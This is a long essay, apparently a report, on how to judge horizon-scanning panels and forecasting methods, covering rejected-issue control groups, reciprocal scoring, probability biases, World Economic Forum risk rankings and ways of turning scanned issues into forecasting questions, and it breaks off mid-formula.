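Taleb is right that a simple count of hits can mislead. A panel that catches nine minor hazards but misses one pandemic has failed, despite its hit rate of 90%. Scorers should therefore record how much harm each danger did as well as whether the scan listed it. Hits and false alarms are still useful for judging a scan, because it has to include some issues and leave out others.

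### Comparing the shortlist with the rejected issues

To estimate a panel's hit rate, a scorer needs to know what happened to the issues it rejected. Those issues make a natural control group, because the same people considered them at the same time.

The numbers in the next table are invented. A panel considers 80 issues, publishes 20 and rejects 60. Ten years later, judges decide which issues became important.

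| Invented result | Published issues that became important | Rejected issues that became important |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Panel B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Panel C | 5 of 20 (25%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

Panels A and B each published eight issues that became important. But Panel A's choices were four times as likely to become important as the issues it rejected, while Panel B would have done just as well by choosing at random. Panel C is harder to judge, because picking 20 of its 80 issues at random would do at least as well about one time in four. For Panel A, the chance of this is about one in 200. Unless a panel is very good, a scorer will need to combine the results of several scans.

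The best-known check of a scan lacked such a comparison. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 15 topics from the first global conservation scan, which they had helped to run. They judged that five topics, including microplastic pollution, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. Without the same figures for the rejected topics, we cannot tell whether the scanners resembled Panel A or Panel B.

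Britain's main early-warning system for new health technologies predicted which ones would have a large impact, and experts judged their actual impact three to five years later. The system had flagged 71% of the technologies that had a large impact and 27% of those that did not. Of the technologies it flagged, 14% had a large impact, compared with 2% of the rest, so it did clearly better than chance. The 71% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%. New treatments are also much easier to follow than an unprecedented danger, because they pass through trials and licensing.

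A comparison with rejected issues can't reveal a danger that nobody nominated. To find such dangers, the scorer needs an outside list. Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, used databases from the English scanning centre's users and international partners to check whether the centre had identified significant new drugs. An outside list helps only if its compilers looked in different places; otherwise, they may have missed the same things.

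Scorers also need good records. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that the field has no standard guidance for reporting how scanners find, select and rank health technologies. Organisers could solve much of the problem by archiving the full list of nominations, with the original wording and every score, on the day they publish the scan.

### Blind judges and indicators fixed in advance

Judges who know which issues a panel published may look harder for signs that those issues mattered. Organisers can guard against this by shuffling published and rejected issues together, rewriting them in the same style and having outsiders judge them. Some judges will still recognise issues from a well-known scan, so organisers should ask them afterwards which ones they had seen before.

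Blind judging does not remove the effects of publication. A published issue may attract news coverage and research money, which make it look important. It may also lead people to prevent the harm, which makes it look like a false alarm. Taleb and colleagues raise the same problem with epidemic forecasts, where nobody can fairly judge a warning that changes how people behave by whether the predicted infections occurred.

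Organisers could measure this effect by using a lottery for borderline issues. A panel might publish its top 14 issues plus six drawn by lot from the next 12. The panel considered those 12 about equally good, so any later difference between the six it published and the six it did not would come from publication or chance. Six pairs are far too few to tell which, but an annual scan would accumulate 60 pairs in ten years.

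Judges also need to agree on what "became important" means, and it is best to decide this before anyone knows the outcome. For each issue, the panel can write down a few indicators, near-term observable events that would make the longer-term danger more or less likely. For cloud labs in 2019, the indicators might have been these:

- By the end of 2024, at least 20 companies let customers run biological experiments remotely.
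- By the end of 2024, a national government publishes rules for checking those customers.
- By the end of 2024, a court document describes an attempt to misuse such a lab.

The number of companies shows whether the technology is spreading, and the court document shows whether anyone is misusing it. A panel should score the two separately, because a technology can become common without doing the harm people feared.

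Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend choosing indicators strongly related to the long-term outcome but only weakly related to one another. They admit that there is no objective way to ensure that people choose them well. If the panel writes indicators only for its published issues, it also loses the rejected issues as a control group. It should write them for at least a random sample of the rejected issues, before it knows which issues it will publish.

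### Reciprocal scoring

Comparing lists and checking indicators take years, but reciprocal scoring produces a result within days. Organisers divide forecasters with good track records into separate groups and reward each forecaster for predicting another group's median estimate. Two groups could, for example, estimate the chance that a cloud lab will contribute to a major biological attack by 2060, and the organisers could score the forecasters the next day.

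*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why forecasters might answer honestly. In its example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all win by saying zero. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious work and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, their best choice is to do the work too. The method therefore depends on finding conscientious forecasters and keeping the groups from colluding.

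Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers randomly offered each person a prize for accuracy (ordinary scoring), for closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or by lottery. On the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate, reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring, and both beat the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring but still beat the lottery.

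The experiment shows that people can be just as careful when predicting a panel's judgment as when predicting an outcome. But the outcomes were less than four weeks away, and participants could look up recent figures for most of them, so the experiment provides no evidence that skilled groups know much about 2060.

Karger and colleagues also used the method for questions nobody can ever resolve. Two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent if the government introduced them at once. The teams largely agreed, but Karger and colleagues point out in their 2022 report that agreement between teams may come from a shared misconception.

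Reciprocal scoring has a more specific problem for horizon scanning. Suppose a forecaster has read an obscure article in a foreign language that makes a danger look much more likely. If nobody in the other group has seen it, the forecaster will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is

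0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

But scanners look for early signs that very few people have noticed. If each person has only a 1% chance of finding the article, the chance that all 50 miss it is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

Organisers can avoid most of this problem by using reciprocal scoring only after the nominations. Participants would first propose issues, with no reward for agreement. Everyone would then read the evidence for each issue, so the obscure article would no longer be private information when the groups estimated how likely each danger was.

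### If scans are meant to explore

Many scanners would object that this misunderstands their work, which they, like CSER, see as exploration rather than prediction. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on biological invasions, takes the same view. It argues that horizon scanning identifies emerging issues shaped by political, economic and technological change, rather than anticipating which alien species will arrive. If the purpose is to explore, including an issue that comes to nothing is not necessarily a mistake, because people may have learned something by thinking it through.

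That is a good defence of the nomination stage, where the panel should welcome strange ideas, but it works less well once the panel starts choosing among them. The 2020 bioengineering panel scored issues partly on plausibility and grouped them by when they would matter most, and both tasks involve a view about the future. The panel must also have believed that the 20 issues it published deserved more attention than the ones it rejected, since it would otherwise have had no reason to reject them.

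Scanners who decline to be judged on accuracy need some other measure of success. One possible measure is whether readers learn about issues they had not heard of. Organisers could measure this easily, since they already asked participants in the 2020 scan which issues were new to them. But this would not show whether those issues matter.

A more ambitious aim is better decisions. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* expresses the hope that scanning will make sudden confrontations with major changes, such as the introduction of biofuels, less likely. It also describes the annual scans as influential. Confirming that would require showing what governments or conservation groups did differently because of a scan.

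Evidence of horizon scanning's impact is scarce. School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a report for the British government, covers scanning and related methods in eight countries and acknowledges a "limited evidence base" on their impact. Policy-makers told its researchers that they valued the work, but linking a particular exercise to a particular change in policy proved much harder. *Foresight for unknown, long-term and emerging risks, Approaches and Recommendations* urges the British government to use these methods more, but says its authors are still learning how to evaluate their effectiveness.

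The School of International Futures offers weak examples. Singapore has a long-established foresight programme and recovered from the global financial crisis faster than other countries, but it differs from them in many other ways. Some research links companies' foresight to their growth, but successful companies can afford to spend more on foresight.

The report notes that some of the unheeded pandemic warnings before COVID-19 came from foresight exercises. Whether those exercises succeeded depends on whether success means being right about the danger, which they were, or changing what governments do, which they did not. If scanners claim credit for accuracy, they should also accept blame for false alarms.

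Researchers could test the effect on decisions more directly by sending a new scan to a random half of a large group of agencies or grant-makers. Two years later, they could compare how many in each half had changed a budget, a rule or a research plan on one of the listed issues. This would show whether the scan influenced decisions, but to judge whether the changes were wise, the researchers would also have to check which dangers were real.

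## Whether horizon scanning favours vivid and fashionable issues

Critics of horizon scanning suspect that panels choose issues that make good stories or have recently been in the news. Such issues are salient, meaning they come to mind easily, however likely or important they are. Psychologists have found that salience distorts people's estimates of probability in several ways. Their experiments tested individuals answering questions rather than panels choosing issues, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong in a scan than of how often it does.

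### Easily recalled dangers

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman, who named it, asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, and asked another group the same question about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7. The second number should be at least as large as the first, because every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. But most people find it easier to think of words like "running" when they are given the ending.

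News coverage can have a similar effect on how people judge dangers. In a 1970s study, Americans thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes did, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers reported far more homicides than strokes.

How easily people recall examples of a risk is often a sensible guide to how common it is, because common things are usually easier to remember. It is a worse guide for a technology that has not yet caused any accidents, because scanners will mostly recall articles, conference talks and films, which depend on what writers and speakers found interesting.

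Participants in the 2020 bioengineering scan reported which issues they had already heard of. Comparing the scores they gave to familiar and unfamiliar issues could help the organisers check for this bias. Participants were supposed to reward novelty, among other things, so higher scores for familiar issues would be a warning sign.

### Detailed stories

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

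This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, which means judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman also found it with other questions, including one they put to students. The table gives geometric means, a kind of average that limits the influence of a few very high answers.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
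| Forecasters | Superpowers suspend relations: 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland, and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil use falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and use falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think that people start from the chance of the effect given the cause, and do not adjust enough for the chance that the cause never happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance of an invasion and a 20% chance that an invasion would end diplomatic relations. The chance of both is

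0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%,

but the 20% is the figure that comes to mind when reading the story.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so the second group's higher estimate may have been reasonable. Perhaps the first group had not thought of an invasion of Poland, and the second group gave a higher estimate because its version included this plausible route. In that case, the added detail partly corrected a failure of imagination, which is what a horizon scan is meant to do.

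This explanation does not work for another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which students saw both options together. The students read about a man chosen at random from a health survey and judged whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of 115 students, 58% wrongly chose the second option. When the person over 55 was an unrelated man, the error rate halved to 29%. The students seem to have responded to the link between age and heart attacks.

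A scan participant could produce the same effect unintentionally. "An extremist group uses a cloud laboratory to make a crop toxin during a drought" may sound more plausible than "Someone misuses a cloud laboratory" because it explains who would do it and when. But the detailed scenario is less likely, since it covers only a few of the possible kinds of misuse and each added detail can only lower its probability.

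In the 2017 bioengineering scan, however, broad headings tended to outscore the narrower issues they contained. This may be because participants were also scoring impact, and a broad heading covers more harm. Requiring every issue to be specific solves that problem, but the scores still depend partly on how good a story each issue makes.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps over those that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of success once the previous one has worked. The attack has a chance of

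0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

Now suppose a laboratory could have an accident in 50 independent ways, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

The accident is more likely but harder to turn into a good story, because any particular version of it is very improbable. A panel that judges issues by their most convincing scenario could select too many deliberate plots and too few ordinary malfunctions.

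### Splitting a danger into parts

People also tend to give an event a higher probability when somebody lists the ways in which it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", or how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s(A)* is the support for one description and *s(B)* is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of *A* is

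s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "a cloud laboratory has a serious accident" has a support of 1 and "no serious accident" has a support of 4. The judged probability of an accident is 1/5, or 20%. Someone then replaces the general description with three specific accidents: a robot spills a toxin, a customer mislabels a sample, or a hacker changes an order. If each has a support of 0.6, their total support is 1.8 and the judged probability rises to 1.8/5.8, or 31%, even though nobody has learned anything new about how safe the laboratories are.

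Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the chance that a random death in the United States had a particular cause. Some students estimated the chance of a whole category, such as natural causes, while others separately estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes.

| | Whole category | Sum of three separate estimates | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
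| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Unpacking raised both estimates, which moved the one for natural causes closer to the truth and the one for unnatural causes, such as accidents and homicide, further from it. Listing the routes to a danger may therefore help people who have overlooked many of them, as the fault-tree experiment suggests, but people who already overestimate a dramatic danger will probably overestimate it even more.

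Support theory does not fit all the evidence. It implies that estimates for two opposite statements should add up to 100%, but the NATO officials in Friedman's study gave pairs of answers that added up to 110%. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how typical the examples used in unpacking were, and did not find the increase in estimated probability that the theory predicts. They think people interpret a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members. In related experiments, listing untypical examples even made people think the whole category was less likely. A panel that illustrates a danger only with untypical examples could therefore underestimate it.

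### Tetlock's scenario exercises

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock tested scenario exercises, which consultants sell to companies partly as a cure for overconfidence. He had political experts imagine ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average total for Canada was 158% afterwards. The exercises also led the experts to raise their estimates for events that did not happen.

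Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and more readily admit mistakes. Foxes usually forecast better. In this exercise, though, the foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors, while hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017, first published in 2001) found a similar difference in how experts think about the past. Those with strong theories were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly turned out differently.

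In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that imagining a future made it seem more likely to experts than to well-informed non-specialists, especially if it involved change, and that extra detail made the problem worse. Once the experts saw that their totals were impossible, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates and foxes to move towards the new ones. LeCompte describes the evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy as limited, so the effect on the totals is better supported.

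This is awkward for people who organise scans, because they want open-minded specialists to take part. Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% would not be enough to correct them. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After imagining several kinds of break-up, the expert gives 78% to staying together and a total of 80% to the break-ups. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 51%.

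Members of a typical scan panel would not see a suspicious total, because they do not give probabilities. The z-scores in the 2020 bioengineering scan offer some protection against inflated scores. If an exciting workshop leads a participant to add 100 points to every issue, that participant's average also rises by 100, and no z-score changes. But if the participant adds 100 points only to the issues with the best stories, those issues move up the list.

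### The World Economic Forum's risk rankings

The World Economic Forum has published a list of global risks every year since 2006. Its rankings show how much expert opinion can change in a short time. Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021) reports that infectious disease ranked tenth for impact in the 2020 report, which used a survey from before COVID-19, and first in 2021. It had last ranked first in 2006, when many people were worried about bird flu.

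By 2024, infectious disease had fallen to 23rd of 34 in the ranking of risks for the next two years. In the ranking for the next ten years, it had fallen from sixth in 2022 to 19th. *How misperceptions of risk could undermine global risk resilience*, by Iannuzzi Zubler of Zurich Insurance, attributes this to people's tendency to rate a risk as more likely when they have just experienced it. Iannuzzi Zubler says the underlying risk of an epidemic stayed fairly flat throughout.

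The rise to first place is easier to defend than the later fall. People who answered the survey in late 2020 were living through a pandemic that would kill about two million people by January 2021. They had seen how much damage a pandemic could do to the world economy, so it was reasonable to raise their estimate of its impact. The end of the emergency was a much weaker reason to think that the next pandemic would be less likely or less harmful over the following decade.

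Even so, the rankings exaggerate the change. A risk can fall many places because people have become more worried about others, such as war. The Forum also added 12 risks to its list in 2021, and it later replaced its rankings by impact with rankings by severity over two and ten years. Respondents ranked infectious disease tenth in 2020, which is fairly high, so it would be unfair to say they had overlooked it.

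The twenty-year look-back in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) contains similar cases. The bursting of an asset bubble ranked among the top long-term risks during and just after the 2007–08 financial crisis, then fell sharply as the economy recovered. War between states was not among the leading two-year risks in the 2023 report. Two years later, 23% of respondents chose it as the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2025, a larger share than for any other risk.

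Not every change fits this pattern. The ten-year ranking of war rose from 24th to seventh between 2010 and 2011. The Syrian civil war began in March 2011, after the Forum had published that year's report in January, so it can't explain the rise, although the Forum suggests it may have been part of the reason. Environmental risks have also stayed near the top for too long to be a passing fashion. Extreme weather has been in the top six long-term risks every year since 2014, and biodiversity loss rose from 37th in 2009 to second in 2025.

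The short-term list seems to change more readily than the long-term one. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 survey, extreme weather fell from second to fourth in the ranking of risks for the next two years, and biodiversity loss fell five places. They remained first and second in the ranking for the next ten years. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of trade, finance and technology as weapons, became the top two-year risk. An organiser who wants to reduce the effect of the latest news might therefore ask about a longer period.

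Technological risks have been among the most volatile in the Forum's rankings, and the categories have changed as well. In 2006 they included nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields and "pervasive computing", and in 2025 they included misinformation, cyber warfare and harm from AI. Some of this change must reflect real technological progress, but nobody can tell from the rankings how much.

The Forum's survey is good evidence that experts' concerns follow events, but weak evidence about what a structured horizon-scanning panel does with those concerns, because the two methods differ. Forum staff write the survey's list of risks, and in the 2025 edition about 900 people rated 33 risks without first having to discuss them or defend their answers. A scanning panel nominates its own issues, investigates them and looks for novelty. That should make it less likely to choose last year's disaster,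 but perhaps more likely to choose a technology that has recently become exciting.

Researchers could test for this bias more directly by counting how many news articles mentioned each of the 83 issues on the 2020 bioengineering panel's long list in the year before the panel met. If heavily covered issues were more likely to reach the final 20 but no more likely to become important later, that would be good evidence that the panel favoured fashionable issues. If they were also more likely to become important, the panel may have been using the news sensibly.

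### How well the usual defences work

Scan organisers know about these problems and try to limit them. Their best-tested method is anonymous scoring. Dalkey's experiments and the Great Barrier Reef study both support it, but both used questions with factual answers, so they do not show that anonymous scoring reduces a panel's preference for vivid issues.

There is a good reason to doubt that it would. Anonymity protects people from pressure to agree with a senior colleague, but it does nothing about an article that they have all read. Suppose 25 participants each misjudge an issue by about 20 points in random directions, and the article leads all of them to overrate it by a further 15. Averaging reduces the random error to

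20 / √25 = 4 points,

but the shared error is still 15 points.

A varied panel can help reduce shared errors if its members get their information from different places. CSER recommends variety in discipline, geography, life experience and prior beliefs, among other things, but a biologist and a lawyer from different continents may still follow the same technology news. The intelligence tournaments support pooling varied judgements in general, but they do not show which kinds of variety would keep a scan from favouring fashionable issues.

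Scoring novelty separately from plausibility and impact would at least show why an issue had done well. If an issue scored 90 out of 100 for novelty but 20 for plausibility, the organisers could ask whether it belonged on the list. The 2020 panel used a single combined score, so its results can't show whether separate scores would have changed the list. Separate scores could also introduce a new bias, because participants may mistake newly popular issues for new ones. Asking them whether they had heard of an issue, as the 2020 organisers did, is a more objective measure of novelty.

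CSER also recommends secretly appointing devil's advocates, but its guide cites no experiments on them. Psychologists have tested appointed dissenters elsewhere, mostly in groups making business decisions. Groups with a devil's advocate generally did better than groups that simply followed an expert's advice. But in experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who really disagreed with their group prompted more ideas than people openly playing the part. Keeping the role secret may reduce this disadvantage. The 2020 scan's two secret nominators did unusually well at getting their issues onto the final list, but this shows only that the panel liked their ideas. If the panel favoured vivid issues, that might have helped speculative nominations too.

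An easier remedy is to ask about frequencies. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of respondents gave a higher answer to the second question. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did so. Tversky and Koehler also found a smaller unpacking effect with frequencies. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with much of his approach but not with using it to dismiss the original findings. An organiser could ask, "Of 100 emerging issues like this one, how many would cause serious harm within ten years?" This is harder to answer for an unprecedented danger, because people may disagree about which issues are like it.

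Discussion is less dangerous than Dalkey feared, at least when groups know how to do it well. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone, some to work alone but see how others had answered, and some to join online teams of up to 25 people. The teams were the most accurate, followed by those who could see other people's answers. The researchers had also taught the teams how to criticise one another constructively, so discussion may not fully explain the teams' greater accuracy.

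The trained teams did badly on one tournament question, which was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on past incidents, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams' average Brier score was 1.44 on the tournament's scale from 0 to 2, roughly what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to about 19%. One surprise doesn't show that teams handle surprises badly, and 15% may have been a good estimate.

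### Training people to think in scenarios

The same tournament also provides the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can help. In its first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught forecasters to imagine more futures, question their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. Probability training taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and avoid overconfidence.

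In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed results for 384 forecasters who each answered more than 30 questions. A lower Brier score indicates more accurate forecasts.

| Training | Forecasters | Average Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 0.42 | |
| Probability | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Scenario | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |

Chang and colleagues found no real difference between probability training and scenario training. Mellers and colleagues analysed a much larger group, including people who had answered fewer questions and people in teams, and found that probability training worked better. In both analyses, scenario training was better than no training.

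This result seems to contradict Tetlock's earlier exercises, possibly because the training warned people about the mistakes his experts had made. It told them not to overpredict change or give competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The forecasters also knew they would be scored. The experiment therefore supports combining scenarios with checks on probability, but it can't show what the scenarios would have achieved alone. Its questions stayed open for only about three months on average, so it is unclear whether the benefit extends to technologies that may take decades to develop.

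In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show what kind of reasoning they had used. Forecasts explained by comparison with similar past events had an average Brier score of 0.17, while those explained by wildcards, accidents and "black swans" averaged 0.40 (lower scores are more accurate). Comparisons may not have caused the difference, since people may have used them on easier questions. Still, the results suggest that a scan panel should at least ask how often similar warnings have come true before it scores a striking new one. For example, before ranking a new laboratory technique as a likely weapon, the panel could check how many earlier techniques prompted the same fear and how many of those were misused.

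### Popular questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms can also favour fashionable subjects, because people usually choose which questions to answer. In the first year of the intelligence tournament, participants answered an average of 48 questions, although 85 counted towards the scores. Public platforms often feature their busiest questions prominently, so early interest in a question can attract more forecasters.

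Forecasters' preference for popular questions may do less harm than it seems. Suppose a platform has 100 questions and receives 10,000 forecasts, of which 6,000 go to the ten most popular questions. Those ten receive 600 forecasts each, and the other 90 receive about 44 each. If individual forecasts have independent errors of about 20 percentage points, averaging reduces the typical error to 0.8 points on a popular question and 3 points on an unpopular one. The loss of accuracy becomes serious when a question gets only four forecasts, which leaves an error of 10 points, or when forecasters stop updating their answers. An organiser could pay people extra to answer neglected questions. Dangers that nobody has written a question about are a bigger problem.

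Popular questions get more attention, but their popularity does not have to raise the probabilities that forecasters give. A forecaster who regularly says 60% for dramatic events that happen 20% of the time will soon have a poor record, a form of correction that scan participants do not get. However, the Brier score penalises exaggeration much less when the events are rare. A forecaster could spend years giving a 3% chance to frightening accidents whose true chance is 0.5%, a sixfold exaggeration, and still rank near the top of a tournament.

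## Methods that turn scanned issues into forecasting questions

An issue on a horizon scan's final list is usually too broad for a single forecasting question. Several groups have therefore tried writing a set of questions about each issue and working out how much they would learn about it from the answers. They have tested some of these methods and only described others.

### Question clusters

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining scenarios with Tetlock's clusters of small questions. Planners write several scenarios for the distant future. For each one, they write a cluster of questions about the next few years whose answers would suggest whether the world was heading toward that scenario. Forecasters estimate and update the probabilities, and planners revise the scenarios as the forecasts change and the questions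 resolve.

Their example uses four scenarios that RAND had published for China in 2050, called "Triumphant China", "Ascendant China", "Stagnant China" and "Imploding China". For the first, they suggest questions like these:

- Will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, on 31 December 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will China's global television network have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster?

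All such questions must pass the clairvoyance test. Forecasts on them can give a warning before anything happens. If good forecasters raised the chance of China taking the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy could use that information at once. Scoblic and Tetlock do not think one such change should settle the argument about China's future, but they think policy-makers should reconsider their strategy if forecasts across the whole cluster of questions move the same way.

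They also want the questions in each cluster to be varied, because events that share a cause provide less evidence than separate ones. Suppose planners give "Triumphant China" a 25% chance, and three events happen that are each twice as likely under that scenario as under the others. If the events are separate pieces of evidence, the odds rise from 1:3 to 8:3, a probability of 73%. If all three reflect the same year of fast growth, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability rises only to 40%.

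The answer to the first two questions was no, since China did not take the island and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023. Growth above 10% was always very unlikely, so its absence should hardly change anyone's view of 2050. The television question has a different weakness, which is that the Chinese network could now win the comparison without gaining viewers, because the US government put almost all of Voice of America's staff on leave in March 2025.

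### A trial of question clusters

In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of what Scoblic and Tetlock had proposed. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025, which differed in whether tensions between the United States and China rose and whether the AI industry boomed. The researchers broke each scenario into trends that would come before it, such as rising tensions, and chose measurable quantities for each trend. For tensions, they used trade between the two countries, visas for highly skilled Chinese people, American opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

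About 1,000 people, mainly graduate students, had registered to make forecasts on CSET's platform, Foretell. The researchers compared the crowd's forecast for each quantity with a projection of its past trend, then divided the difference by the projection's 95% confidence interval. For trade in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion. The "trend departure" was therefore

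142 / 156 ≈ 0.9.

Averaging this with the figures for the other three quantities gave 0.6 for rising tensions. Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely.

The researchers were right about the tensions, but the crowd was wrong about trade. U.S.-China trade was about $657 billion in 2021, close to the $647 billion that the past trend implied. With the real figure, the score for rising tensions would have been about 0.4, though few people would say that relations between the two governments improved that year. Americans were buying a lot of Chinese goods during the pandemic, so trade was a poor measure of political tension.

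An early CSET analysis of the 16 questions of this kind that had resolved suggested that crowds might be good at predicting when a quantity would depart from its trend.

Page and colleagues also left out a fourth scenario, in which tensions fell and the AI industry declined, because they and the experts they consulted thought it unlikely. That was reasonable for a small pilot, but they could have asked the forecasters how unlikely it was. Like the 10% to 90% range in the intelligence tournaments, leaving out scenarios that seem unlikely could exclude a new danger before any forecaster considered it.

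In a second trial, CSET looked at why experts disagreed about the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. The researchers surveyed 17 experts and policy-makers and separated those who expected the relationship to improve from those who did not. The two groups gave significantly different forecasts of Americans' confidence in the military, large technology companies' revenue, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. Nearly 400 forecasters on Foretell answered the same questions, and their forecasts were closer to the pessimists' on all three. The questions gave the two groups specific points to debate, although they could have agreed on all three forecasts and still disagreed about the relationship.

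According to CSET, Foretell became part of a larger forecasting programme for the US government in January 2022. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar process, also based on scenarios and forecasts, that the initiative's team uses for decision-makers who want a broad view.

### Conditional trees

Writers of a question cluster have to guess which questions will be informative. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to measure how informative a question is. They looked for indicators that would change people's estimates of the probability of one distant outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram of such indicators that shows how much each would raise or lower the probability of that outcome.

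The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and extinction risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their own estimate of the risk. They then suggested events that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and that would greatly raise their estimate. They chose the best one, added detail, and usually repeated the exercise for two later dates. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

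A separate team, rather than the interviewees, worded the questions precisely. It produced 75 questions and tried to keep as much as possible of each interviewee's meaning. One interviewee worried that AI systems might shut many people out of some important part of life, as a blacklist would, and that the response would be inadequate. The resulting question is whether any of several things will happen by 2030, such as AI systems keeping at least 1% of a country's population from some of their money for a year, or keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

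That question is much easier to resolve than the original worry, but it leaves out the inadequate response. It could also resolve "yes" for an ordinary reason. According to the question's text, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime, more than one for every hundred people in the country. If an automated fraud check froze as many accounts for a year, that might count, even if nobody thought AI had become more likely to cause extinction.

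### The value of information

Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. For every indicator, they estimated its probability and the risk of extinction if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects their uncertainty about the final outcome to fall once they learn whether the indicator happened.

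Write *p* for the current probability of the final outcome and *q* for the probability of the indicator. Let *p₁* be the probability of the outcome if the indicator happens, and *p₀* the probability if it does not. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write the formula as

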